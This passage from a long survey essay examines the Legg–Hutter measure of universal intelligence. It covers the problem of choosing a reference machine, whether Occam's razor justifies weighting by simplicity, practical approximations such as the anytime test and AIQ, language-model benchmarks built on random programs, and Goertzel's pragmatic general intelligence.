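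In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to remove the choice of reference machine. He starts with a string of a million random bits. On an ordinary computer, the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about a million bits long. A contrived computer could print the string when given "0", and run any program as the ordinary computer would when given "1" followed by that program. The contrived computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary computer needs about a million to imitate the contrived one. So perhaps unnatural computers are the ones that are hard to imitate.

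Müller turned this idea into a random walk among computers. After a universal computer reads a random bit, it acts as another computer on the rest of the input. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each computer, those shares would measure how natural each computer is, and using them as weights in an average would give a measure of complexity independent of any particular machine.

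Müller proved that a random walk among all universal computers does not settle into stable shares of time spent at each one. The proof constructs an endless chain of computers in which each is very likely to lead to the next. A walk that starts at the first has at least a 29% chance of following the chain forever. Some smaller sets of computers do have stable shares, such as a set in which a particular input string resets every computer to the same state. But someone has to choose the string, and Müller shows that relabeling the outputs of any set with stable shares gives another set that works just as well.

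The random walk therefore does not single out one natural machine. Müller goes further and argues that every similar attempt must fail, because people can always encode the same objects as strings in different ways. For a box of gas, one encoding might list the particles' positions first and another their velocities. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same ambiguity, because it uses the complexity of an environment's number on a list, and someone has to choose the order of the list. This is a strong reason for pessimism, but Müller has not proved that every attempt must fail.

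Another proposal accepts a machine only if it and some agreed machine can each simulate the other using a short translation program. This would exclude Müller's contrived computer. Leike and Hutter object that this only shifts the problem to choosing the agreed machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the objection and states that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

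Requiring short translators between machines still allows some very bad machines. Let e be the trap that gives reward only if the first action is not "left", and build the new machine with ten zeros as before. Imitating the old machine on the new one takes ten extra bits. Imitating the new machine on the old one takes only a few instructions and a description of the trap, which is very simple. Both translators are short, yet AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that avoids "left" at the start scores at least 0.5. A strict enough limit on translator length would exclude this machine, but it might also exclude most ordinary programming languages.

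**Treating rewards and punishments alike.** More recent work looks for properties that a good reference machine should have, without claiming that only one machine has them. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) study versions of the measure in which rewards can be negative. One natural requirement is that an agent should score zero if its actions would stay the same when rewards and punishments were swapped, as is true of every agent that ignores rewards. Another is that if one agent seeks punishments exactly as a second agent seeks rewards, their scores should be equal in size and opposite in sign. The 2023 paper proves that the two requirements are equivalent, although the second looks stronger.

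On any symmetric machine, an agent that does nothing scores exactly zero because it ignores its rewards, so Leike and Hutter's most embarrassing example no longer arises. But symmetry does not prevent bias toward one kind of task. Starting from a symmetric machine, someone could assign the program "10" to a series of chess games and "11" to the same series with all the rewards reversed, then add ten zeros to the front of every other program. The new machine would still be symmetric, but the highest scores would go to agents that can work out from their rewards whether to win or lose at chess, and other skills would hardly count.

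*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) considers using the universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. Hibbard proposes an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because people describe the physical world largely with numbers. He also sets a minimum program length, so that no one-bit program can take half the weight, and a maximum, so that the number of environments is finite. These are sensible ways to design a test, but they justify the weights by physics or by what people have found useful, and so partly give up the idea that mathematics alone should set them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that universal machines are not unique and simply fixes one as its reference.

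### Whether very capable agents would rank alike

Legg and Hutter also hoped that the choice of reference machine would matter less for agents that can handle a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter refuted this for arbitrary machines by showing that the AIXI agent that scores highest on one machine can score almost nothing on another. Nobody has proved it for natural machines, and that version cannot be stated precisely without an agreed definition of "natural".

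Legg and Veness defend a weaker version, that AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could first practice on environments drawn from the test. This would help with the simple trap, because AIXI would learn what happens after "left". It might not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior unless the practice also showed the results of actions AIXI had not chosen, because it would not try the actions it needed to learn about. Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents, including every agent anyone can build. For these, the best available evidence would be a ranking that stayed the same across several machines chosen by people with no stake in the result.

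## Whether Occam's razor justifies the simplicity weighting

Legg and Hutter defend their weights with Occam's razor. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An intelligent agent prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits its observations.
2. A test of intelligence should reward this preference on average.
3. The preference pays off on average only if simple environments count for more than complex ones.
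4. So a test of intelligence should give simple environments more weight.

Legg and Hutter support the first premise with a typical IQ question, which asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, because each number is twice its position in the list. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. For any fifth number you choose, some polynomial fits the first four and continues with that number. All of these answers are consistent with the four given numbers, and examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

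The second premise includes "on average" because a good guess can fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" earns the note and "No" loses it. By the 13th round any sensible player says "Yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" in that round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but Legg and Hutter don't want a test to count that as intelligence.

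### From the agent's beliefs to the tester's weights

The third premise is right about cases like the number sequence. Suppose a test contains two environments that both begin 2, 4, 6, 8, but one continues with 10 and the other with 58. If they have equal weight, an agent that predicts 10 does no better than one that predicts 58. The tester can reward the simpler guess only by giving the simpler environment more weight.

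This argument supports much less than the full formula, though. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between hypotheses that fit the same observations. Chess and a two-button game look different from the start, so an agent doesn't need a preference for simplicity to tell them apart. A tester could give chess a thousand times the weight of the button game and still reward agents for using Occam's razor, as long as simple variants of each game had more weight than complicated ones. The argument therefore doesn't explain why chess should get almost no weight.

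An agent that knows nothing about its environment may need a simplicity prior to get started, but a tester often knows where people will use the system. Suppose orders in a warehouse follow either a simple pattern, with a 10-bit description, or a complex one, with a 20-bit description. The simplicity prior gives the simple pattern 1,024 times as much weight. However, the tester has records from 100 similar warehouses, and 90 of them follow the complex pattern. A system that can only handle the simple pattern would score 99.9% with simplicity weights but succeed in only 10% of the warehouses.

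The same prior would do little lasting harm to a learning agent. Ten observations, each twice as likely under the complex pattern as under the simple one, would cancel the 1,024-to-1 odds. The tester's weights don't change with evidence, so a poor choice of weights continues to affect the final score.

Legg and Hutter could reply that they are measuring general intelligence, with no particular use in mind, so their tester knows as little about the environment as the agent does. This is a fair defense of the definition, but it doesn't help anyone predict how a system will perform in a known setting.

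The argument also depends on what kind of principle Occam's razor is. People treat it as a rule for reasoning, a claim that the world is simple, or a convention for setting weights, and each version needs its own defense.

### A rule for reasoning

The best defense of Occam's razor as a rule comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when success on past data carries over to new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates it with a shopper who charts the color and softness of mangoes already tasted and looks for a boundary between good and bad ones. Straight lines can't fit every possible sample, so a line that fits a large sample will probably work about as well on new mangoes. Curves of unlimited complexity can fit any sample, so a perfect fit gives little reason to expect success on new mangoes.

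A theorem shows that a guarantee of this kind exists exactly when the set of allowed models has a limited ability to fit arbitrary data. The guarantee requires that new mangoes come from the same source as the old ones, but not that the true boundary is simple. If no straight line works, the shopper will see the poor fit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sterkenburg, who calls this defense "an honest epistemic justification".

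The theorem is of little help to Legg and Hutter because it is about sets of models, whereas their weights apply to individual environments. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar criticism of recent explanations that credit deep learning's success to a preference for simple individual models. In their view, these explanations rely on the word "simplicity" where earlier ones relied on a theorem.

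A theorem that seems to justify weighting by simplicity also holds for other weightings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* to bound how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. With 20,000 training examples and 99% confidence, the bound is about 4 percentage points for a model with a 100-bit description and 13 points for one with a 1,000-bit description. But the bound is tighter for models given more weight before anyone sees the data, whatever the reason for that weight. Anyone who had given the 1,000-bit model a weight of 2^(−100) in advance would get the 4-point bound for it.

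### The charge of circularity

Legg and Hutter also write that the 2^(−K) weights essentially solve long-standing problems about inductive inference. They are referring to Solomonoff prediction, a method of forecasting with such weights that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The method favors simple continuations of the data, and Solomonoff proved that its forecasts converge on the truth under a condition that looks mild. Together these facts seem to show that preferring simplicity leads to the truth.

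Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that Solomonoff's theory of prediction does not justify Occam's razor. The argument for the razor is that Solomonoff's predictors, which favor simplicity, do well under a mild condition: the process generating the data must be "effective", roughly meaning that a computer can approximate its probabilities. But a theorem from 2013 shows that these predictors are exactly the Bayesian forecasters that assume an effective process and choose their initial weights by an effective rule. The argument therefore amounts to the claim that forecasters who assume an effective process do well if the process is effective.

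The limit on a Bayesian forecaster's total error depends only on the weight it first gave to the true hypothesis. The limit is the same whether the hypothesis got that weight because it is short or because it was picked at random.

In a later chapter, *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) adds that the method is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. No program can carry out the method exactly, and any program that approximates it loses this reliability. The proof adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable forecaster of zeros and ones, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the forecaster is, yet the forecaster never learns to predict it. Every real learning system therefore fails to learn some computable sequences,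 and Sterkenburg thinks studying these blind spots is more useful than aiming for universality.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds a related conflict between two defenses of the method. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of reference machine by saying that different versions of the method eventually agree, and the worry about computability by proposing computable approximations. But these approximations do not always eventually agree, so the second answer undermines the first.

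I think it is circular to use Solomonoff's theorem to prove that simplicity is a guide to truth. This is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure, since a definition of intelligence can reward Occam's razor without proving it. But a high score isn't evidence that the razor works in general, because the weights guarantee that it will work within the measure.

### A claim about the world

If simple environments were more common, a tester would have a good reason to give them more weight. One argument for expecting this is that if an unknown program generates whatever the agent faces, we can represent our ignorance of the program by treating each of its bits as a coin toss. Each extra bit then halves a program's probability, as in Legg and Hutter's weights. But the coin tosses describe only our ignorance, and the argument doesn't show that real environments are generated by such a random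 process.

In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (2018), Dingle, Camargo and Louis looked for a similar pattern in models from science and finance. An input–output map is a rule that turns inputs, such as RNA sequences, into outputs, such as folded shapes. They fed random inputs into several maps and estimated each output's complexity with a compression algorithm. They predicted that an output's probability would be at most about 2^(−aK−b), where K is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants that differ between maps.

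| Map | Share of outputs that half the inputs lead to | Value of a | Fall in the limit for each extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding of RNA | under 0.1% | 0.32 | 20% |
| Daily biological rhythm | 2% | 0.31 | 19% |
| Financial trading | 0.6% | 0.60 | 34% |
| Plant growth | 3% | 0.13 | 9% |

The prediction held up well in all four. The limit falls more slowly than Legg and Hutter's weights, which halve with each added bit of complexity, but the rates depend partly on the compression algorithm and aren't directly comparable. Still, they show that a bias toward simplicity can be strong without the weights halving at each bit.

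A fifth map multiplied each input by a 32 × 32 grid of randomly chosen 1s and −1s and recorded which numbers in the result were negative. A few outputs were again far more common than the rest, but this time they were no simpler. Dingle and colleagues explain that the grid contains too much arbitrary detail. When they built grids by repeatedly shifting one simple row, the bias toward simple outputs returned. Their prediction therefore requires a simple map, as well as many more inputs than outputs. To conclude that simple outcomes are more common in nature, one has to assume that nature's rules are simple, which is a large part of what the evidence was supposed to show.

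The formula also sets only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. Complex outputs can be more common in total because there are many more of them. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies the rare simple outputs and concludes that they somewhat weaken the case for Occam's razor in the physical world. In one setting, predictions based on complexity were only 63% accurate.

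Researchers have since found the bias in more systems. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists protein structures, neural networks and dynamical systems among the examples. But *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that nobody has yet determined which systems will show it.

Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real tables and image collections, counting the size of the network as part of the compressed file. Most of the labels compressed far below the size expected of random ones. They also turned tables, including records of airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still predicted well, which suggests that very different kinds of data share some structure.

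This is good evidence against treating all possible datasets as equally likely, but it falls far short of supporting 2^(−K). CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 images in ten categories, and random labels for it would take about 199,000 bits. Even if the real labels compressed to a tenth of that, the task's weight would be about 2^(−20,000), too small to matter to the score. A task can therefore be far simpler than noise and still be too complex to affect Legg and Hutter's measure. People also tend to collect datasets that they expect to contain a pattern, so these may be simpler than a fair sample of the world.

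Goldblum and colleagues found a bias toward simplicity in language models too. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and untrained models also favored repetitive sequences. This bias helps explain why one kind of model can learn many tasks, but it is only indirect evidence about the world, since the untrained models had not been trained on any data from it. In a similar 2025 experiment, the bias of networks with randomly set parameters matched a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg further objects that this match identifies one particular bias, and that every forecaster favors simplicity by some measure.

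### How much simplicity helps

In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter study the search problems of the no-free-lunch theorems, in which a method tests points one at a time. When these problems are weighted by simplicity instead of equally, some methods do better than others once there are enough points to search. Some tasks would still be hard, though, even in a world that followed the simplicity prior exactly.

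Two functions can each be 0 everywhere except for a single 1, which is at the first point in one function and at a point with no short description in the other. The first point is easy to describe, so the first function gets more weight, even though each function is a rearrangement of the other. Under the simplicity weighting, a search for the 1 therefore does better if it checks easily described points first.

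The advantage is limited because some simple functions are still hard to search. Consider functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. With a million points, about 20 bits are enough to specify the location of the 1, so all these functions are fairly simple. But if every location is equally likely, finding the 1 takes about 500,000 tests on average, and no strategy does better, because each 0 rules out only the point tested. Doubling the number of points doubles the number of such functions and roughly halves the weight of each, so together they keep roughly the same share of the total weight. If 1% of the total weight were spread evenly over these functions, any method would need at least 5,000 tests on average for a million points and 50,000 for ten million.

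The real share could be much smaller than 1%, so this result allows large differences between methods. A second proof, which covers only computable methods, gives an even weaker limit. For a method with a 100-bit description, the limit is on the order of 2^(−100) times the number of points, or less than one test for a space of 10³⁰ points. The paper therefore warns against being too pessimistic. Still, weighting by simplicity does not ensure that intelligence makes much difference on the tasks that count most.

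### A convention

One could also adopt 2^(−K) without claiming anything about the world. An infinite collection of tasks needs weights with a finite total, and a shared standard lets people compare results. Simplicity weighting also has the advantage of dominance, which means that for any computable weighting there is a positive constant c such that every task's simplicity weight is at least c times its weight under that weighting. Any task with positive weight under a computable scheme therefore keeps some weight under this one, although c may be too small for this to matter in practice.

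Other weightings satisfy Occam's razor equally well. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes that one could choose any function that decreases as complexity rises, with 2^(−K) as one example. Suppose agent A earns full reward in one 10-bit environment, agent B earns full reward in three 11-bit environments, and neither earns anything elsewhere. If each extra bit halves the weight, B's score is 1.5 times A's. If each extra bit divides the weight by four, B's score is 0.75 times A's. Both rules favor simple environments, so Occam's razor doesn't determine which agent is more intelligent.

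## Tests that approximate the simplicity weighting

Nobody can run the Legg–Hutter measure as a test, because it adds up an agent's performance in infinitely many environments, over unlimited time in each, and weights each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which no program can calculate. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could calculate K for any string. With a few more instructions, it could go through every string in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But the extended program would itself be a description of that string, far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity could not be above a million bits.

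In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) explain why the obvious repair of drawing some environments at random, limiting the number of steps and estimating K would make a poor test. An environment with a one-bit description would come up half the time, and they estimate that the 16 or so environments with descriptions of at most four bits would have about 95% of the weight. The exact share depends on the reference machine. On many machines, some of the most likely environments also give every agent the same reward.

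Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test that chooses environments to suit the subject. A year later, Legg and Veness introduced the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which instead uses thousands of random programs as environments.

| Exact measure | Anytime test | AIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity K | Program length plus a penalty for slow responses | Never calculated; short programs simply come up more often |
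| Every computable environment | A sample that adapts to the subject | A random sample, usually 10,000 programs |
| Unlimited interaction | A time limit that grows during the test | A fixed number of cycles, up to 100,000 |

### The anytime intelligence test

The anytime test grew out of the C-test, a set of letter series from the late 1990s. One easy item is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. People's C-test scores correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test, but other researchers then showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test in which the subject also has to act. They called it "anytime" because the examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score, though longer tests give more reliable scores.

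One approximation replaces Kolmogorov complexity, K, with a computable quantity, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time over a fixed number of interactions. With logarithms in base 2, a 20-bit program that takes at most 1,024 computing steps to respond has a complexity of 30. This keeps very slow environments out of the test. But the formula counts the environment's computing time, not the agent's, so factoring a huge number can still count as simple.

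Every environment must also meet two conditions:

- **Reward-sensitive:** At every point, the subject must have at least two courses of action that lead to different rewards within a set number of steps. Checkers fails this condition, because some positions are lost whatever the player does. Giving more points for losing later would fix that.
- **Balanced:** Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero in the long run.

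The test then works as follows:

1. Start with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment at about the current level. If none is left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
3. Let the subject act until time runs out, and record its average reward.
4. Raise or lower the level by half the reward, as a proportion. From level 10, a reward of 0.6 leads to level 13 and a reward of −0.2 leads to level 9.
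5. Increase the time limit by half and return to step 2.

The score is the average of the recorded rewards. To stop subjects from making a few lucky moves and then resting, the test ignores part of the record of anyone who stops early. A subject that makes ten moves in the first tenth of the time and then does nothing is scored only on the first move.

This procedure abandons the 2^(−K) weights. Each environment in the sample counts equally, and the subject's success determines how complex the sample becomes. Capable subjects therefore spend little time on trivial environments, but the scoring penalizes slowness. Someone who needs a second to act scores nothing in the first 35 environments, which together take about three seconds. A 20-minute test includes about 50 environments, so a perfect record in the other 15 would give an average of only 0.3. Reaching 0.5 would take about seven weeks.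 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also offer a version that counts steps instead of time, which removes this penalty.

More seriously, the score leaves out the level reached. The level rises as long as the subject succeeds, so if a subject eventually reaches environments where it earns nothing, its average will approach zero, however high that level is. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect intelligent subjects to keep earning something, because complex environments contain simple patterns, but they had not confirmed this for their measure of complexity.

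### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness avoid calculating complexity by drawing programs at random, bit by bit. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so the sampling itself produces the simplicity weighting. This saves a lot of computation. For the C-test, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces random values. The procedure has five steps:

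1. Draw symbols at random until the symbol that ends the program comes up.
2. Delete pointless code, such as an instruction to add 1 followed by one to subtract 1. Discard the program if it can't both read the agent's actions and write an output.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's latest actions and returns a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. Discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, as about 10% do.
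4. Repeat the trial with all rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.
5. Average the rewards over all the programs.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, using 10,000 programs for each except the last, which was too slow for that many. After 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
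| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Also adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI ranked lower because its complex model takes a long time to learn, while the other agents kept their order. Changing the number of symbols on the tape or swapping the positions of reward and observation made little difference to the results.

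The ranking is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI, the top agent on the exact measure, so its first place mainly shows that the agent and the test both work as approximations. The changes to the machine were also small, and all the agents were learning algorithms from the same branch of AI.

The AIQ shows that trivial environments need not dominate in practice. In a sample of 200,000 acceptable programs, slightly under 40% had ten symbols or fewer. This is partly because there are many more long programs than short ones, and partly because a very short program is less likely to contain both a read and a write instruction.

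In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) changed the sampling itself. They used a similar language to generate training data for neural networks, and drawing programs from an uneven distribution gave them 137 times as many "interesting" ones. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any such change has the same effect as ordinary random sampling on some other universal machine, so filtering out dull programs this way amounts to choosing a different reference machine.

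### People against a simple learning algorithm

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the anytime test to people and to Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that records how well each action has worked in each situation. This version did not adapt to the subject and had seven environments, each with three to nine randomly connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, repeated a random sequence of moves, leaving positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. Subjects could see the whole board but had to find out which character was which.

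The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. All the environments together took 350 steps, or a little over 20 minutes at four seconds per step. The 20 participants were PhD students and staff from a university department. They saw colored squares and neutral symbols, so that no image, such as a skull and crossbones, would reveal which symbol stood for Evil. The researchers tested Q-learning on the same 20 sets of environments, after trying 400 combinations of its settings on other random environments.

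| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in average reward, 0.022, was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Twenty people is a small sample, but the published statistics imply a 95% margin of error of about 0.07. The true difference might favor people by 0.05, but a large human advantage on this test is unlikely.

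Insa-Cabrera and colleagues see this as a problem with the test, because they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent. They acknowledge their simplifications and the favorable settings, but suspect that the simplicity weighting is the cause. They think it favors very simple patterns and leaves no room for rich interaction, even in complex environments. They want more weight on environments where subjects build on earlier knowledge and interact with one another.

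Their verdict assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Insa Cabrera (2011) states this openly in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, a master's thesis from the same project, where one aim was to check that the scores matched the expected difference between people and the algorithm. Hardly anyone would accept the tie as a discovery, although someone fully committed to a non-human standard could. It seems reasonable to trust the judgment that people are more intelligent over a new test, but doing so lets human judgment help decide which mathematical measure is right. Legg and Veness relied on similar expectations when they checked whether their test ranked agents in a sensible order.

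### A bad approximation or a bad weighting

The algorithm did as well as people partly because of how the test approximated the simplicity weighting. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues drew each move of Good and Evil at random, so the routes had little structure beyond repetition. A universal machine could also have produced routes that followed a rule, such as reversing direction after every lap. Legg and Veness suspect that the random routes helped the algorithm, because algorithms are well suited to simple random patterns.

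People didn't pull ahead in the larger environments, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. They should have if the only problem had been that the environments were too easy. Participants found some of the most complex patterns very difficult, but these were just longer random sequences.

Legg and Veness looked through their test programs and found that those with fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, while many with around 30 seemed incomprehensible. Moving weight from short programs to long ones therefore replaces trivial tasks with arbitrary ones. A random draw of long programs would almost never produce a task like running a shop. A more accurate approximation would not help, because the exact measure also gives such tasks almost no weight.

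### Language models and random programs

More recently, researchers have tested language models on sequences from randomly generated programs. These tests involve no actions or rewards, so they are closer to the C-test than to the full measure.

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) show a model a sequence of numbers and ask for the shortest program that produces the sequence. Some sequences come from audio recordings, human DNA and Wikipedia text. Others come from random programs in a small language, where shorter programs are more likely. The language has no recursion, so it is not universal.

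On the sequences from random programs, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct program 44.7% of the time and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model 33.3%. Both date from 2024 and are now far from the best available. A much smaller model, trained on a million examples from the same generator, reached 92.5% on these sequences but at most 0.1% on real data. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for between 36% and 84% of the real sequences, depending on the type of data. But when Yoran and colleagues examined a sample of correct programs from the two large models, more than 95% of those for real data mostly repeated the sequence instead of compressing it.

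The Legg–Hutter measure ranks AIXI first because AIXI's initial beliefs match the test's weights, so by that logic, training on the test's own generator isn't cheating. But few people would call the small model more intelligent than GPT-4o. The small model's score reflects how well it fits one generator, and the same may be true of the score Q-learning got after the researchers had tuned it on similar environments.

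*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the complexity of sequences by running a very large number of small programs. Three time-series models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a hidden recursive pattern, one model was right 70% of the time and the other two barely 50%, no better than guessing. The formulas that chatbots wrote for number sequences grew longer and less structured as the sequences became more complex. Across the tests, newer versions of a model often did worse than older ones.

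King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that leading language models are still far from AGI. This follows only if compressing such sequences is a good measure of general intelligence. The chatbots tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from 2024. When a newer model does worse on this test, it may have become less capable, or the test may measure something that matters little for the work people give the model.

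Other recent tests use programs or problems that people chose. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the output of real programs without running them. The best setup was right 93.0% of the time for shorter runs and 77.0% for longer ones. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on human-chosen problems in BF and four other unusual programming languages, but it has no human results for comparison.

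Random programs are now also used to train models. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that large networks trained on them did better on some other prediction tasks, and *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) trains models on programs for a BF-like machine. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that such models generally only approximate the ideal predictor. Still, anyone who gives a language model a test like the AIQ would have to check whether it had already been trained on the same kind of program.

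## Conditioning simplicity on the human world

A task like running a shop would have a much shorter description, and therefore much more weight, if the program describing it could rely on existing definitions of money, customers and shelves. Legg and Hutter note in their 2007 survey of intelligence tests that one could "bias the test to reflect world knowledge" by measuring each environment's complexity given some body of background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and François Chollet later went further and let the tester specify directly which tasks count.

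### Complexity given background knowledge

The conditional complexity K(μ | D) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces environment μ when given the background knowledge D as input. The length of D does not count toward this total. The weight of μ becomes 2^(−K(μ | D)).

Suppose the shortest description of chess is again the 3,896-bit BootChess program, and D is a 100-megabyte archive that includes it. A program can now produce chess by giving the code's position in the archive, which takes about 27 bits, along with its length and an instruction to run it. If that comes to 50 bits in all, the weight of chess rises from about 10⁻¹¹⁷³ to about 10⁻¹⁵. Wikipedia would probably help less, since it explains the rules in English and the program would also need a way to turn English into code.

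Even with this enormous gain in weight, human tasks still weigh less than trivial ones. A two-button game with a 5-bit description, for example, weighs about 35 trillion times as much as chess. A program can ignore D, so K(μ | D) exceeds K(μ) by at most a few bits, and conditioning therefore can't lower the weight of such games much.

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* proposes a method that sounds similar but works differently. It starts from the simplicity prior and updates it on a period of observations that fit a chosen model of the world. The update lowers the weight of environments that contradict what people have seen. Suppose there are only three environments, which differ in what happens when someone drops an object, and D is a physics textbook with records of a thousand drops.

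| Environment | Complexity | Complexity given D | Share of weight, simplicity prior | Share of weight, given D | Share of weight after updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects hang in the air | 5 bits | 5 bits | 99.2% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Objects fall | 12 bits | 6 bits | 0.8% | 33.3% | 99.9996% |
| Objects fall until a certain future date, then rise | 30 bits | 24 bits | 0.000003% | 0.0001% | 0.0004% |

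Given the textbook as background knowledge, the environment where objects fall has a shorter description, but a world where nothing falls still has two thirds of the weight. Updating on the records rules out that world. It can't rule out a world where objects start rising next year, because that world fits every record so far. Its weight is low only because its description is 18 bits longer, so the simplicity prior still determines the relative weights of worlds that the evidence can't distinguish.

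In a comment on the proposal, its author argues that updating also makes the choice of reference machine matter less, especially with a detailed model of the world. That seems right for predicting the kinds of things people have already observed. But it doesn't deal with Leike and Hutter's traps, because a trap that looks exactly like our world until the test begins fits the records perfectly, and a contrived reference machine can still give it a very short description.

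Neither method helps much with choosing goals. Legg and Hutter's environments include rewards, but records of falling objects contain none. A world like ours that rewards sitting still fits the data just as well as one that rewards curing diseases, and its description is shorter. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* raises a version of this problem, noting that for some goals the best agent is very simple and never needs to model the world. The proposal does not solve this problem.

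### Explicit distributions over environments and goals

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, separated goals from environments and gave each its own distribution. Goertzel wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with some specialization. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates the formula for this "pragmatic general intelligence", which in slightly simplified notation is:

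Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Π(π) | The pragmatic general intelligence of agent π |
| Σ | Add up over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T |
| ν(μ) | The weight of environment μ |
| γ(g, μ) | The weight of goal g in environment μ |
| τ(g, μ, T) | 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval as long as T, otherwise 0 |
| V(π, μ, g, T) | The reward that π can expect for pursuing g during T |

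If hospitals have a weight of 0.1, and diagnosis has a weight of 0.6 among the goals people pursue in hospitals, then diagnosis in a hospital has a weight of 0.06. The same goal can have a different weight in another environment. Someone who prefers the simplicity prior can use it for ν, so the formula includes Legg and Hutter's weights on environments as one option.

The time factor replaces Legg and Hutter's rule that the total reward from any environment may not exceed 1. It makes sense to judge a chess game after an hour but not after a second. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and V adds these rewards up, so a 1,000-step goal can contribute up to 1,000 and a ten-step goal at most 10. Unless the tester sets γ to compensate, long tasks dominate the score. Perhaps they should, but it is better for the tester to decide that deliberately than to let it follow from how rewards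 are summed.

Goertzel also defines an efficient version, which divides the reward by the computing resources the agent used. An agent that earns 0.2 with one unit of computing scores 0.2, while an agent that earns 0.9 with ten units scores only 0.09, even though people would prefer the second agent for many purposes.

A separate measure, intellectual breadth, uses entropy to capture how evenly an agent's efficiency is spread over different contexts. An agent that can cope with only one context has a breadth of 0. An agent that performs equally in eight equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 3 bits, whether it does well or badly in them, so breadth means little without the main score.

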